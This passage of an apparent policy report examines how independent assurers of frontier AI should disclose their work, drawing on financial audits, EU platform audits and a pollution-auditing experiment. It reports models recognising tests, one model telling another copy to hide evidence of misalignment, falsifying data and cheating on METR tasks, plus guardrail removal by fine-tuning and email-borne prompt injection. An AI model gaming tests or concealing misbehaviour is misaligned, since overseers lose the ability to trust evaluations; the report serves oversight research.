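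Banking also shows that secrecy can do harm even when there is an overseer. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings that its depositors couldn't see, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Bank supervisors have a special reason for secrecy, since bad news can start a run on a healthy bank, but AI developers face no close equivalent.

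Without an overseer, outsiders must often take the parties' word for what happened in private. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers investigated. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. They may well be right, but readers can't compare the versions. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent checks.

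Supporters of limited disclosure can reply that published indicators need an overseer too. Unless somebody checks the assurer's timesheets and accounts, readers have to trust the assurer's figures. Supporters can also point out that an overseer can be created quickly. Congress passed the law that established the PCAOB about eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

The first reply is correct, but an unchecked figure still gives a journalist or a former employee something specific to contradict. The second is less reassuring, because it took a scandal to produce the law, and an insurer writing a policy today can't wait for a scandal or a law. The case for secrecy would be much stronger once some organization had the power to inspect assurers and a record of using it.

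### Which indicators would help an attacker

Ten of the 17 candidate indicators reveal nothing an attacker could readily use:

- fee dependence, selection and publication control
- relevant expertise
- access level and requests granted
- person-days and time before release
- re-performance and inspection results

A low number of person-days might suggest that a model is easy to attack, but it doesn't show how. The other seven indicators need more care, and the table shows one possible way to divide each of them.

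| Indicator | Publish | Keep confidential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims examined | The proportion, such as 7 of 10 | Details of an untested safeguard that would show where to attack |
| Internal models | Whether the assurer examined any | Their names and capabilities |
| Number of findings | The count by severity | The methods behind them |
| Time to fix | The median for fixed findings | The number and nature of open findings, until a fix or a deadline |
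| Omissions | The number, with a general reason for each | The missing material |
| Version match | Whether the differences could affect the result | Exact changes to filters |
| Later incidents | The count | The technique, until the developer blocks it |

Without the deadline for open findings, a developer could keep a problem secret by never fixing it. Software security researchers already set similar deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

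The other reasons for confidentiality still apply to some of the ten indicators. Assurers can pad their person-days, and a re-performance rate based on three repeats is mostly noise. But these reasons do little to justify hiding who pays the assurer, who chose it and who can block its report. If publishing fee dependence pushed assurers to find more clients, the measure would have become a target, but readers would be better off.

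## Whether one statement can carry an open-ended safety claim

In the invented Heron 2 example, Cedar's conclusion covered one kind of attack on one version of one product. Developers often make much broader claims, for example that a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. This is an *open-ended safety claim*, a claim that harm won't occur across uses, attackers and conditions that nobody can list in advance.

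A financial auditor works with agreed criteria, a threshold for errors, one company's accounts for a completed year, and invoices that don't change when examined. An assurer giving a single opinion on an open-ended AI safety claim would lack most of these.

### Criteria and thresholds

An AI assurer can choose between several sets of rules, which don't all cover the same risks. Brundage and colleagues compared the developers' own policies, the California and New York laws on frontier AI, and the EU's code of practice. All of them fully cover information security, but only the EU code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour by the model. Company policies and the EU code partly address harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the two state laws don't address them at all. An assurer could therefore give a developer a clean conclusion under New York's law without checking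 whether its chatbot makes users emotionally dependent.

Thresholds are even harder to apply to safety claims. An auditor with a £2 million materiality threshold can ignore a £200 error, because it would take 10,000 of them to reach the threshold. But a single failure of a safeguard against biological weapons could matter. The acceptable failure rate is therefore tiny, and showing that a safeguard meets it takes a huge number of tests.

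### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose an assurer tests a safeguard n times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

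p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, the assurer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the clean trials alone can't show that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
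| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Cedar's 3,000 attack emails were therefore just enough to support its claim of fewer than 1 success in 1,000. The last column assumes that every use is as risky as a trial. Most emails aren't attacks, so the real number would be lower. If 1 in 10,000 emails contained hidden instructions, a billion emails would include 100,000 attacks, of which up to 100 could succeed.

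Aircraft engineers have the same problem. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run a billion hours of test flights. Engineers instead estimate the failure rates of separate parts and argue that the parts won't fail together.

A similar argument might work for Heron 2, which has two layers. In testing, 24 of 3,000 attacks (0.8%) succeeded against the model. Suppose that in a separate test the filter blocked all 3,000 forbidden emails, so that it misses at most about 0.1%. Both layers would then fail in roughly 1 attack in 125,000 (0.8% × 0.1%). But this assumes that an email that succeeds against the model is no more likely than any other to get past the filter. A reader who saw only the conclusion wouldn't know that it depended on this assumption.

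### Attackers and new uses

The 3/n rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often try many variations on the same trick. Suppose Cedar's 3,000 emails were 100 variations on each of 30 tricks, and all variations on a trick succeeded or failed together. Cedar would then have run only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be close to 10% instead of 0.1%.

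Attackers don't choose tricks at random either. If 1 trick in 1,000 works, a random choice succeeds 0.1% of the time, but someone who finds the working trick can use it every time and post it online. Financial auditors face a similar problem because a fraudster chooses where to hide a false invoice, and they accept that an audit may miss fraud. Their problem is milder because a false invoice in one company's books doesn't let thousands of strangers defraud other companies the next day.

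The uses of a general-purpose model change too. Nobody has a list of what customers will do with it next year, or which tools they will connect to it, so an assurer can't draw a representative sample of uses.

### Failing to find a capability

Better prompts, extra tools or further training can bring out abilities in a model that a simple test misses. If a tester gets dangerous help from a model, the model has the capability, but if the tester fails, the model may lack it or the tester may not have found the right method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore describe evaluations as establishing lower bounds on capability.

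Customers can also change a model after the assurer has tested it. Qi and colleagues (2024) removed the safety guardrails from a major commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than a dollar. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safety behaviour.

Failing to get dangerous help from a model is evidence that it can't give any, and the evidence is stronger the harder someone tried. If specialists with fine-tuning access spend three months without getting useful help with a weapon, a criminal using the public product probably won't get any this week. But people keep inventing new ways to get help from a model after its release, and the claim that it *can't* help covers those too.

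### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't apply to normal driving. Volkswagen installed the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

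Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra often remarked that it was probably in a test. METR had already observed "substantial situational awareness" in Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about the evaluation environment. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It warned that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had falsified data far less often than Sol in Apollo's test. The lower rate could reflect a real improvement or the evasion METR described. According to METR, ordinary testing before release can't determine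 which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

More trials don't solve this problem. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Half of Cedar's 3,000 trials would then be uninformative about real use, and the upper bound would double to about 1 in 500. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials would be informative about real use.

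### Accurate about the part, misleading about the whole

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion about a company even when the assurer is right about the system it examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Developers run research models, customised versions and internal tools alongside their public products. An audit limited to the products on sale wouldn't have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during a test.

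*Configuration drift* happens when the settings around a model change after the audit. Suppose Heron 2's developer loosens the filter because it blocks too many legitimate emails, and the filter now misses half the emails it should stop. About 1 attack in 250 would then succeed, four times the rate in the published claim, even though the model hadn't changed.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety and security*. A bank might use one agent to summarise emails and another to make payments based on the summaries. The summarising agent can't move money, and the payment agent never reads outside email. Each might pass its own tests. But an attacker could hide a payment request in an email, and the payment agent might act on it because it came in a trusted summary.

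In a *boundary mismatch*, a company secures its public product well but leaves other assets exposed, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

These errors can affect a long report as easily as a single sentence, though a scope statement makes readers more likely to notice them. Financial auditors avoid some of them because their opinion on a corporate group covers its subsidiaries. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to examine whole companies for the same reason, but they acknowledge that this is hard.

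### Conclusions that go out of date

An accurate conclusion about an AI system may not stay accurate for long, and Brundage and colleagues expect some to become misleading within days or weeks. Payment card security is a much simpler subject, because its standard consists of specific controls that an assessor can check. Even there, the breached organisations in Verizon's 2018 report had passed assessments, but none fully complied at the time of the breach.

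This finding is mildly encouraging about the standard, because it is consistent with full compliance preventing breaches. But it is bad news for anyone who relied on the certificates, because customers couldn't tell from a certificate whether the controls still worked. The evidence is not conclusive, since investigators look harder after a breach than assessors do before one, and many organisations that escaped a breach may also have let their controls lapse.

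### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

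| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would not need them under METR's usual rule but would under either alternative. A reader who saw only one number wouldn't know that whether the promise applied depended on a scoring decision.

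METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring useful work, because customers don't want software that cheats. But here it produces the most reassuring figure, and a model that can exploit flaws in its own test arguably has a dangerous skill.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, and readers can judge it because METR also published the failed measurement and explained what it relied on instead.

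### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Online platforms are the closest thing to a natural experiment. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* confirms that these services must also publish the audit reports.

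The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to Eurlexa's copy of the rules, a positive conclusion on a duty means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied with it. Comments may recommend improvements that don't substantively affect the conclusion.

Many duties are narrow, such as keeping supporting documents. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 are broader, more like a frontier safety claim. They require companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a platform might affect these.

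| Round | Overall opinions | Opinions on individual duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (late 2024) | 18 of 19 services negative | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
| Second (late 2025) | 19 of 21 negative; Snapchat positive with comments; Stripchat positive | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |
| Third (late 2026) | No totals by December 1 | No totals by December 1 |

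Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives the first-round overall result. The other figures come from its *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which uses an analysis by KPMG, itself a DSA auditor. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published their second-round reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that in the third round Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also point out that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

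The overall opinions are nearly useless for comparing services, because almost all are the same. Since only 11% of the first-round opinions on individual duties were negative, a few failures must have been enough to make the overall opinion negative. Anyone could look up the detail, but the first round ran to almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte, another DSA auditor.

Auditors gave much more favorable opinions on systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found mostly positive opinions on Articles 34 and 35, with or without comments. Only X received negative opinions. Auditors declined to give a conclusion for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the European Commission was already investigating them.

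According to Albert, most auditors examined only procedure, checking whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Companies must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but didn't judge whether any particular launch had needed an assessment.

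*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY copied the text of the law as its criteria for auditing Facebook, and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's parent company, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give any assurance about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. This is a very large exclusion, because many of the risks people worry about come from the system that recommends videos.

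An outside review of the same risk assessments was far less favourable. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied those from 2023 to 2025, identified five major gaps, and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form. This is an advocacy group's view, and a company can comply with a law without producing a useful document. Even so, a positive opinion would have given readers little warning of such problems.

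Companies also decide what their risk assessments cover. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that X did not assess Grok, the chatbot built into its platform, in any of its three annual reports. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to create at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. An auditor who checked only the risks X listed could not have warned about this risk.

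The standard form of opinion is only part of the problem. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and in the first year there were no agreed benchmarks for systemic risk. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, used the same form of opinion but was much more critical. It found, for instance, that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

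That change may also explain part of the fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6%. The percentages add up to 100 without any withheld conclusions, so KPMG appears to have left those out. If so, some of X's negative opinions dropped out of the count because its new auditor withheld its conclusions.

AI developers will soon face these audits too. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so an auditor will eventually have to give an opinion on how well OpenAI handles ChatGPT's systemic risks.

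### Claims that suit a single conclusion

Defenders of the single conclusion can reply that auditors already deal with one open-ended question, whether a company will survive. Auditors examine whether management had good grounds for assuming, when it prepared the accounts, that the company would keep trading, and whether it disclosed any serious doubts, but they don't predict whether the company will survive. An AI assurer could similarly conclude that a developer had reasonable grounds for releasing a model. This is probably the best reply for broad claims, but the DSA audits suggest that assurers may end up checking whether a developer has the right documents instead of whether its reasons are good.

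Defenders of a single statement have a stronger case when the claim is narrow. Brundage and colleagues give a sample AAL-2 conclusion in which the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that "the release gate was followed", meaning that the company did the checks it requires before a release. This claim is narrow because the release has already happened, the records are finite, and the company's own rules provide the criteria.

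The DSA audits support this reply. In the second round, Article 16(5) drew the most negative opinions. It requires platforms to send timely notices to people who report content and to tell them how they can appeal. KPMG found that 43% of audit reports gave a negative opinion on it. Auditors were evidently willing to fail their clients when they could check a specific requirement.

The table applies the five conditions to typical developer claims:

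| Developer's claim | Does a single favourable conclusion fit? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We followed our release procedure for this model." | Yes | The event is over, and the assurer can compare the records with the procedure. |
| "We monitored all of the model's tool use last quarter." | Yes, for that quarter | The assurer can compare complete usage logs with the monitoring records. |
| "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 emails with hidden instructions will make our agent leak data." | Only with a scope statement and validity conditions | The claim has a threshold, but attackers adapt and settings change. |
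| "Our model can't help a novice build a biological weapon." | No | Testers may have missed a method that works, and new methods will appear. |
| "Our model doesn't pursue hidden goals." | No | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. |

A single statement works best for claims such as whether a developer followed its own release procedure. The public cares more about other claims, since a developer can follow a weak procedure perfectly. But an insurer would still want to know if a developer had skipped its own checks.

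An *unfavourable* conclusion can be short for any of the five claims, because one clear counterexample is enough. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess its risks properly, an open-ended duty on which most auditors had passed other services. One verified case in which a model gave a novice effective help with a biological weapon would disprove the developer's claim. If an assurer finds no such case, it should report what it tried, what access it had and how long it spent.

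## Whether published indicators track the quality of assurance

An assurer's reported hours, access and fee may not show how good its work was, though readers will judge the work by them. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI, but regulators and researchers have studied it in financial auditing for almost twenty years. Researchers have also run a randomised experiment on environmental auditors in India, and New York City has made employers publish audits of their hiring software.

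### The PCAOB's 28 candidates

In October 2008, an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended that the PCAOB find out whether it could develop indicators of audit quality and require firms to publish them. The committee hoped this would help shareholders vote on auditors and help small audit firms compete with large ones. The PCAOB's *Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators* (2015) set out 28 candidates, which its staff had chosen from about 70.

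| Group | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit professionals | 12 | Partner workload, industry expertise, staff turnover, training hours |
| Audit process | 8 | Link between pay and quality ratings, compliance with independence rules, inspection results |
| Audit results | 8 | Restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published), timely warnings that a client might fail, lawsuits |

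The PCAOB wanted these indicators because outsiders see only a standard report that "cannot be used to distinguish auditors from one another". When choosing candidate indicators, its staff considered whether firms would start managing their work to improve the numbers. They also warned that the indicators were not benchmarks. A high ratio of junior staff to partners might be a bad sign in one audit and reasonable in another, so the figures would mainly help someone who could question the auditor about them. Some of what matters most, such as an auditor's scepticism towards management, is hard to measure directly.

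The candidate indicators were hard to test because there was no agreed measure of quality to compare them with. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators*, a board member agreed with those who believed that audits had improved, but added that "we don't have the means to assess this empirically".

Reactions to the list were cautious. According to MACPA, an association of accountants in Maryland, members of the PCAOB's advisory group wanted the board to start with only a few indicators. The Mutual Fund DirectorsForum argued in its *Forum Comment Letter on the PCAOB Audit Quality Indicators Concept Release* (2015) that the measures would be little use to fund shareholders.

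### The 2024 rule and its withdrawal

The PCAOB adopted a shorter list on November 21, 2024. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) would have required audit firms to publish figures in eight areas, in most cases both for the whole firm and for each audit:

| Area | What firms would have reported |
| --- | --- |
| Partner and manager involvement | Hours worked by senior staff relative to junior staff |
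| Workload | Average weekly hours of senior staff, quarter by quarter |
| Training | Average training hours per year |
| Experience | Average years senior staff had worked at accounting firms |
| Industry experience | Average years senior staff had worked in the client's industry |
| Retention (whole firm only) | How many senior staff stayed |
| Timing | Share of hours worked before and after the client's year-end |
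| Restatements (whole firm only) | Audited accounts that clients later corrected, over three years |

Only the last of these describes how an audit turned out. The PCAOB had also proposed reporting how many hours auditors spent on the riskiest parts of the accounts, the nearest equivalent to checking whether an AI assurer examined the claims that matter. It dropped this and three other areas after commenters objected that some of the data would be hard to collect, sensitive or ambiguous. It also avoided the name "audit quality indicators" so that readers wouldn't think the figures measured quality comprehensively.

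The rule applied to any firm that audited at least one of the larger listed companies, which make up most of the US stock market by value. Firms with more than 100 listed clients would have had to file their first firm-wide figures by November 30, 2028, and other firms a year later.

Supporters argued that investors needed comparable figures. Many large audit firms already publish reports on their own quality, but the firms define their measures differently and can drop an unflattering one at any time. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, told the PCAOB that auditors who don't want clients to choose them on price have to give investors another way to judge them.

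Opponents doubted that investors would read the figures. An industry group interviewed 38 institutional investors and found that most didn't know audit firms already publish quality reports. Other critics said that company audit committees could already get this information and, unlike investors, could discuss it with the auditor. The AICPA warned that the rule could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies (WICPA, *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics*, 2025).

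The PCAOB replied that people had made similar objections when it began publishing the names of audit partners, and that its website received over 333,000 searches of that data in 2023. The searches show interest in the names but don't show that they improved anyone's decisions. Most of the 38 investors also said it would be useful to know about the lead partner's background or the team's tenure. Investors may be ignoring the existing reports because those mostly describe whole firms, and investors want to know about particular audits.

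The rule never took effect. It needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose leadership changed with the new administration in January 2025. The PCAOB withdrew it on February 11. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) gives no reason. *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (Ho, 2025) reports that the PCAOB said it would work towards versions that the SEC's new leadership could approve. One of the PCAOB's founding members thought the project was "almost certainly dead". The only board member to vote against the rule had complained that the board rushed it through during the transition. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, objected that audit firms had again prevailed over investors.

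None of this bears on whether the metrics would have worked, because no firm ever filed a form.

### Do these measures predict bad audits?

Researchers have had to test audit quality measures with data from other sources. *Audit Effort and Earnings Management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) examined records of auditors' hours on 9,738 audits in Greece. When auditors worked fewer hours, companies were more likely to inflate their profits, particularly to turn a small loss into a small profit.

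American evidence is less encouraging. The PCAOB cites *The Economics of Audit Production* by Aobdia and colleagues, who found no relationship between effort and several measures of audit quality after controlling for other factors. One difficulty is that an auditor may spend more hours because it is thorough, because the client's records are disorganized, or because the team is inexperienced. The PCAOB decided not to require a separate measure of total effort, partly because audit fees are already public and closely follow hours.

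*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia 2019) compared 15 measures that academics use with the results of inspections by the PCAOB and by audit firms themselves. Only a few agreed well with the inspection results, including restatements, audit fees, and whether the client had just avoided reporting a loss. Restatements are therefore a reasonable sign of a bad audit, but they are rare and may come years later, too late to help someone choosing an auditor today.

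Evidence on whether audit partners with heavier workloads do worse audits is mixed. Sundgren and Svanström (2014) studied Swedish companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors with more clients were less likely to have warned of trouble beforehand. Goodwin and Wu (2016), using Australian data, found no general relationship between partners' workloads and the quality of their audits. They suggested that the partners who take on the most clients are often those who can handle them. A published workload figure would make such a partner look worse than a less able colleague with fewer clients.

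The evidence is also mixed for fee dependence, the indicator that most obviously ought to matter. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined more than 1,000 financially distressed companies and found that auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were no less willing to warn that it might fail. Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation may have kept these auditors honest, and AI assurers have less reason to fear either. Even so, when the SEC made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for other work, more shareholders voted against auditors with high fees of this kind, according to research by Mishra, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) that the PCAOB cites.

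### Inspection grades in the UK

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) already publishes one of the 28 indicators every year. Its inspectors grade a sample of the largest firms' audits, and the FRC publishes the share of each firm's sampled audits that needed no more than limited improvements. Across the largest firms, this share rose from 67% of 88 audits in 2019/20 to 71% of 103 audits in 2020/21.

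Inspection grades have an advantage over staffing figures because a qualified outsider has looked at the work itself. However, the samples are small. Suppose inspectors review 20 of a firm's audits each year, and 75% of all its audits are good enough. Even with random selection, the firm's published score would fall between 60% and 90% in more than nine years out of ten. The rise from 67% to 71% could easily be luck. The FRC also deliberately picks some riskier audits, so it warns readers not to treat the results as typical of a firm's work.

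Frontier AI has far fewer engagements to inspect. An assurer that examines four models a year might have one inspected, and its score would be either 0% or 100%. The inspector's written findings would be much more useful than the score.

### Naming the audit partner

Regulators have also tried publishing the name of the person responsible for an audit. The UK began requiring audit partners to sign reports in their own names in 2009. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found signs of better audits afterwards. Fewer companies reported profits that appeared to have been adjusted to hit a target, and auditors issued more qualified opinions. Audit fees also rose. But the change coincided with the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

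The United States has published audit partners' names since 2017, on a separate form rather than as a signature. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared affected audits with several groups of unaffected ones and found little evidence that quality changed. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) found little reaction from investors either. The American studies have better comparison groups, so expectations for publishing the names of an AI assurer's staff should be modest. Publishing names is still easy, and over many years it could let readers compare a person's past conclusions with what happened next.

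### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on third-party auditing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, many industrial plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited how many plants an auditor could take on and how many years in a row it could audit the same plant.

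Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The experiment lasted two years. At the treatment plants:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random, so the plant had no say in who came.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
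- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

The other plants carried on as before, and the researchers measured pollution there independently to check the ordinary audit reports, which proved mostly false. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit.

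Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time. They reported truthfully on the treatment plants and continued to mislead the regulator about the others. Their skills and qualifications were the same in both cases, so an indicator of expertise would not have helped readers tell the reports apart. Knowing who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone repeated the measurements would have let readers separate the believable reports from the rest almost perfectly.

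The experiment therefore supports three of the candidate indicators for AI: selection, fee dependence and re-performance. It can't show which matters most, because the plants in the treatment group got all the changes at once. It also tested the arrangements themselves, not the effect of publishing them, and publication alone would leave the assurer's incentives much as they were.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Honest AI assurers can disagree about the same model, and an overseer couldn't easily tell such disagreement from dishonesty.

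*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a companion study, suggests that the number of inspections can be a misleading indicator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate at which the same regulator inspected a randomly chosen group of plants. Compliance improved only slightly, though a regulator that published its number of inspections would have appeared to be doing twice as well. The extra visits went to plants at random, whereas the regulator's own inspectors had been better at finding the worst offenders.

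Observational evidence supports the same conclusion about independence but gives more support to expertise. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in supplier factories. Auditors with more training reported more violations, and those who had visited the factory before reported fewer. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because well-trained auditors may have been sent to worse factories.

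### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The main figure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, so publishing a low figure increases the employer's risk of being sued.

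For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. Eighteen employers (fewer than 5%) had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted the notices that the law requires them to give applicants.

These figures don't prove that 373 employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is hiding a bad result. Comparing the 18 published reports could also mislead, because the employers most willing to publish probably had the best numbers.

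The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This re-performance revealed more about the quality of the agency's work than a count of companies reviewed could have.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, had already used the New York law as an example of rules that specify in detail what an audit must contain. They argued that the wider arrangements matter more, such as who selects and pays the auditor, what access the auditor gets and what happens to the report. They also warned that companies can use the reputation of an outside test to make their own claims look credible. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy "according to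 the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology" (the American Civil Liberties Union). That claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected its photographs.

### What outside ratings of AI developers measure

The closest thing to published assurance indicators for AI developers is ratings by outside groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Two indicators directly concern outside verification. One covers whether third parties check the quality and accuracy of the developer's own safety evaluations, and the other covers whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before release.

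Readers don't get a separate score for either. A panel of seven experts gives each company one grade for the whole area of risk assessment, which also covers the company's internal tests and its rewards for people who report flaws. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four an F.

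The written findings are more informative than the grades. The panel found that almost no company gets genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Before METR's embedded work at Anthropic, one reviewer noted that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Yet Anthropic received the same grade as OpenAI, whose outside testing the panel praised, so a customer could not learn about outside checks from the grade alone.

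The Future of Life Institute also asked companies about their financial ties to each outside evaluator and whether the evaluator depended on them commercially. These questions are similar to the fee dependence indicator, but the institute didn't ask what percentage of the assurer's income came from the company. Five of the nine companies returned the survey.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rated only companies' written safety policies. It scored those of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, some of which concern audit and oversight. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. SaferAI published its reasoning, supporting quotes and suggestions for all 780 scores, so a company can point to a passage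 it thinks SaferAI misread, which is an advantage over a panel's confidential grades.

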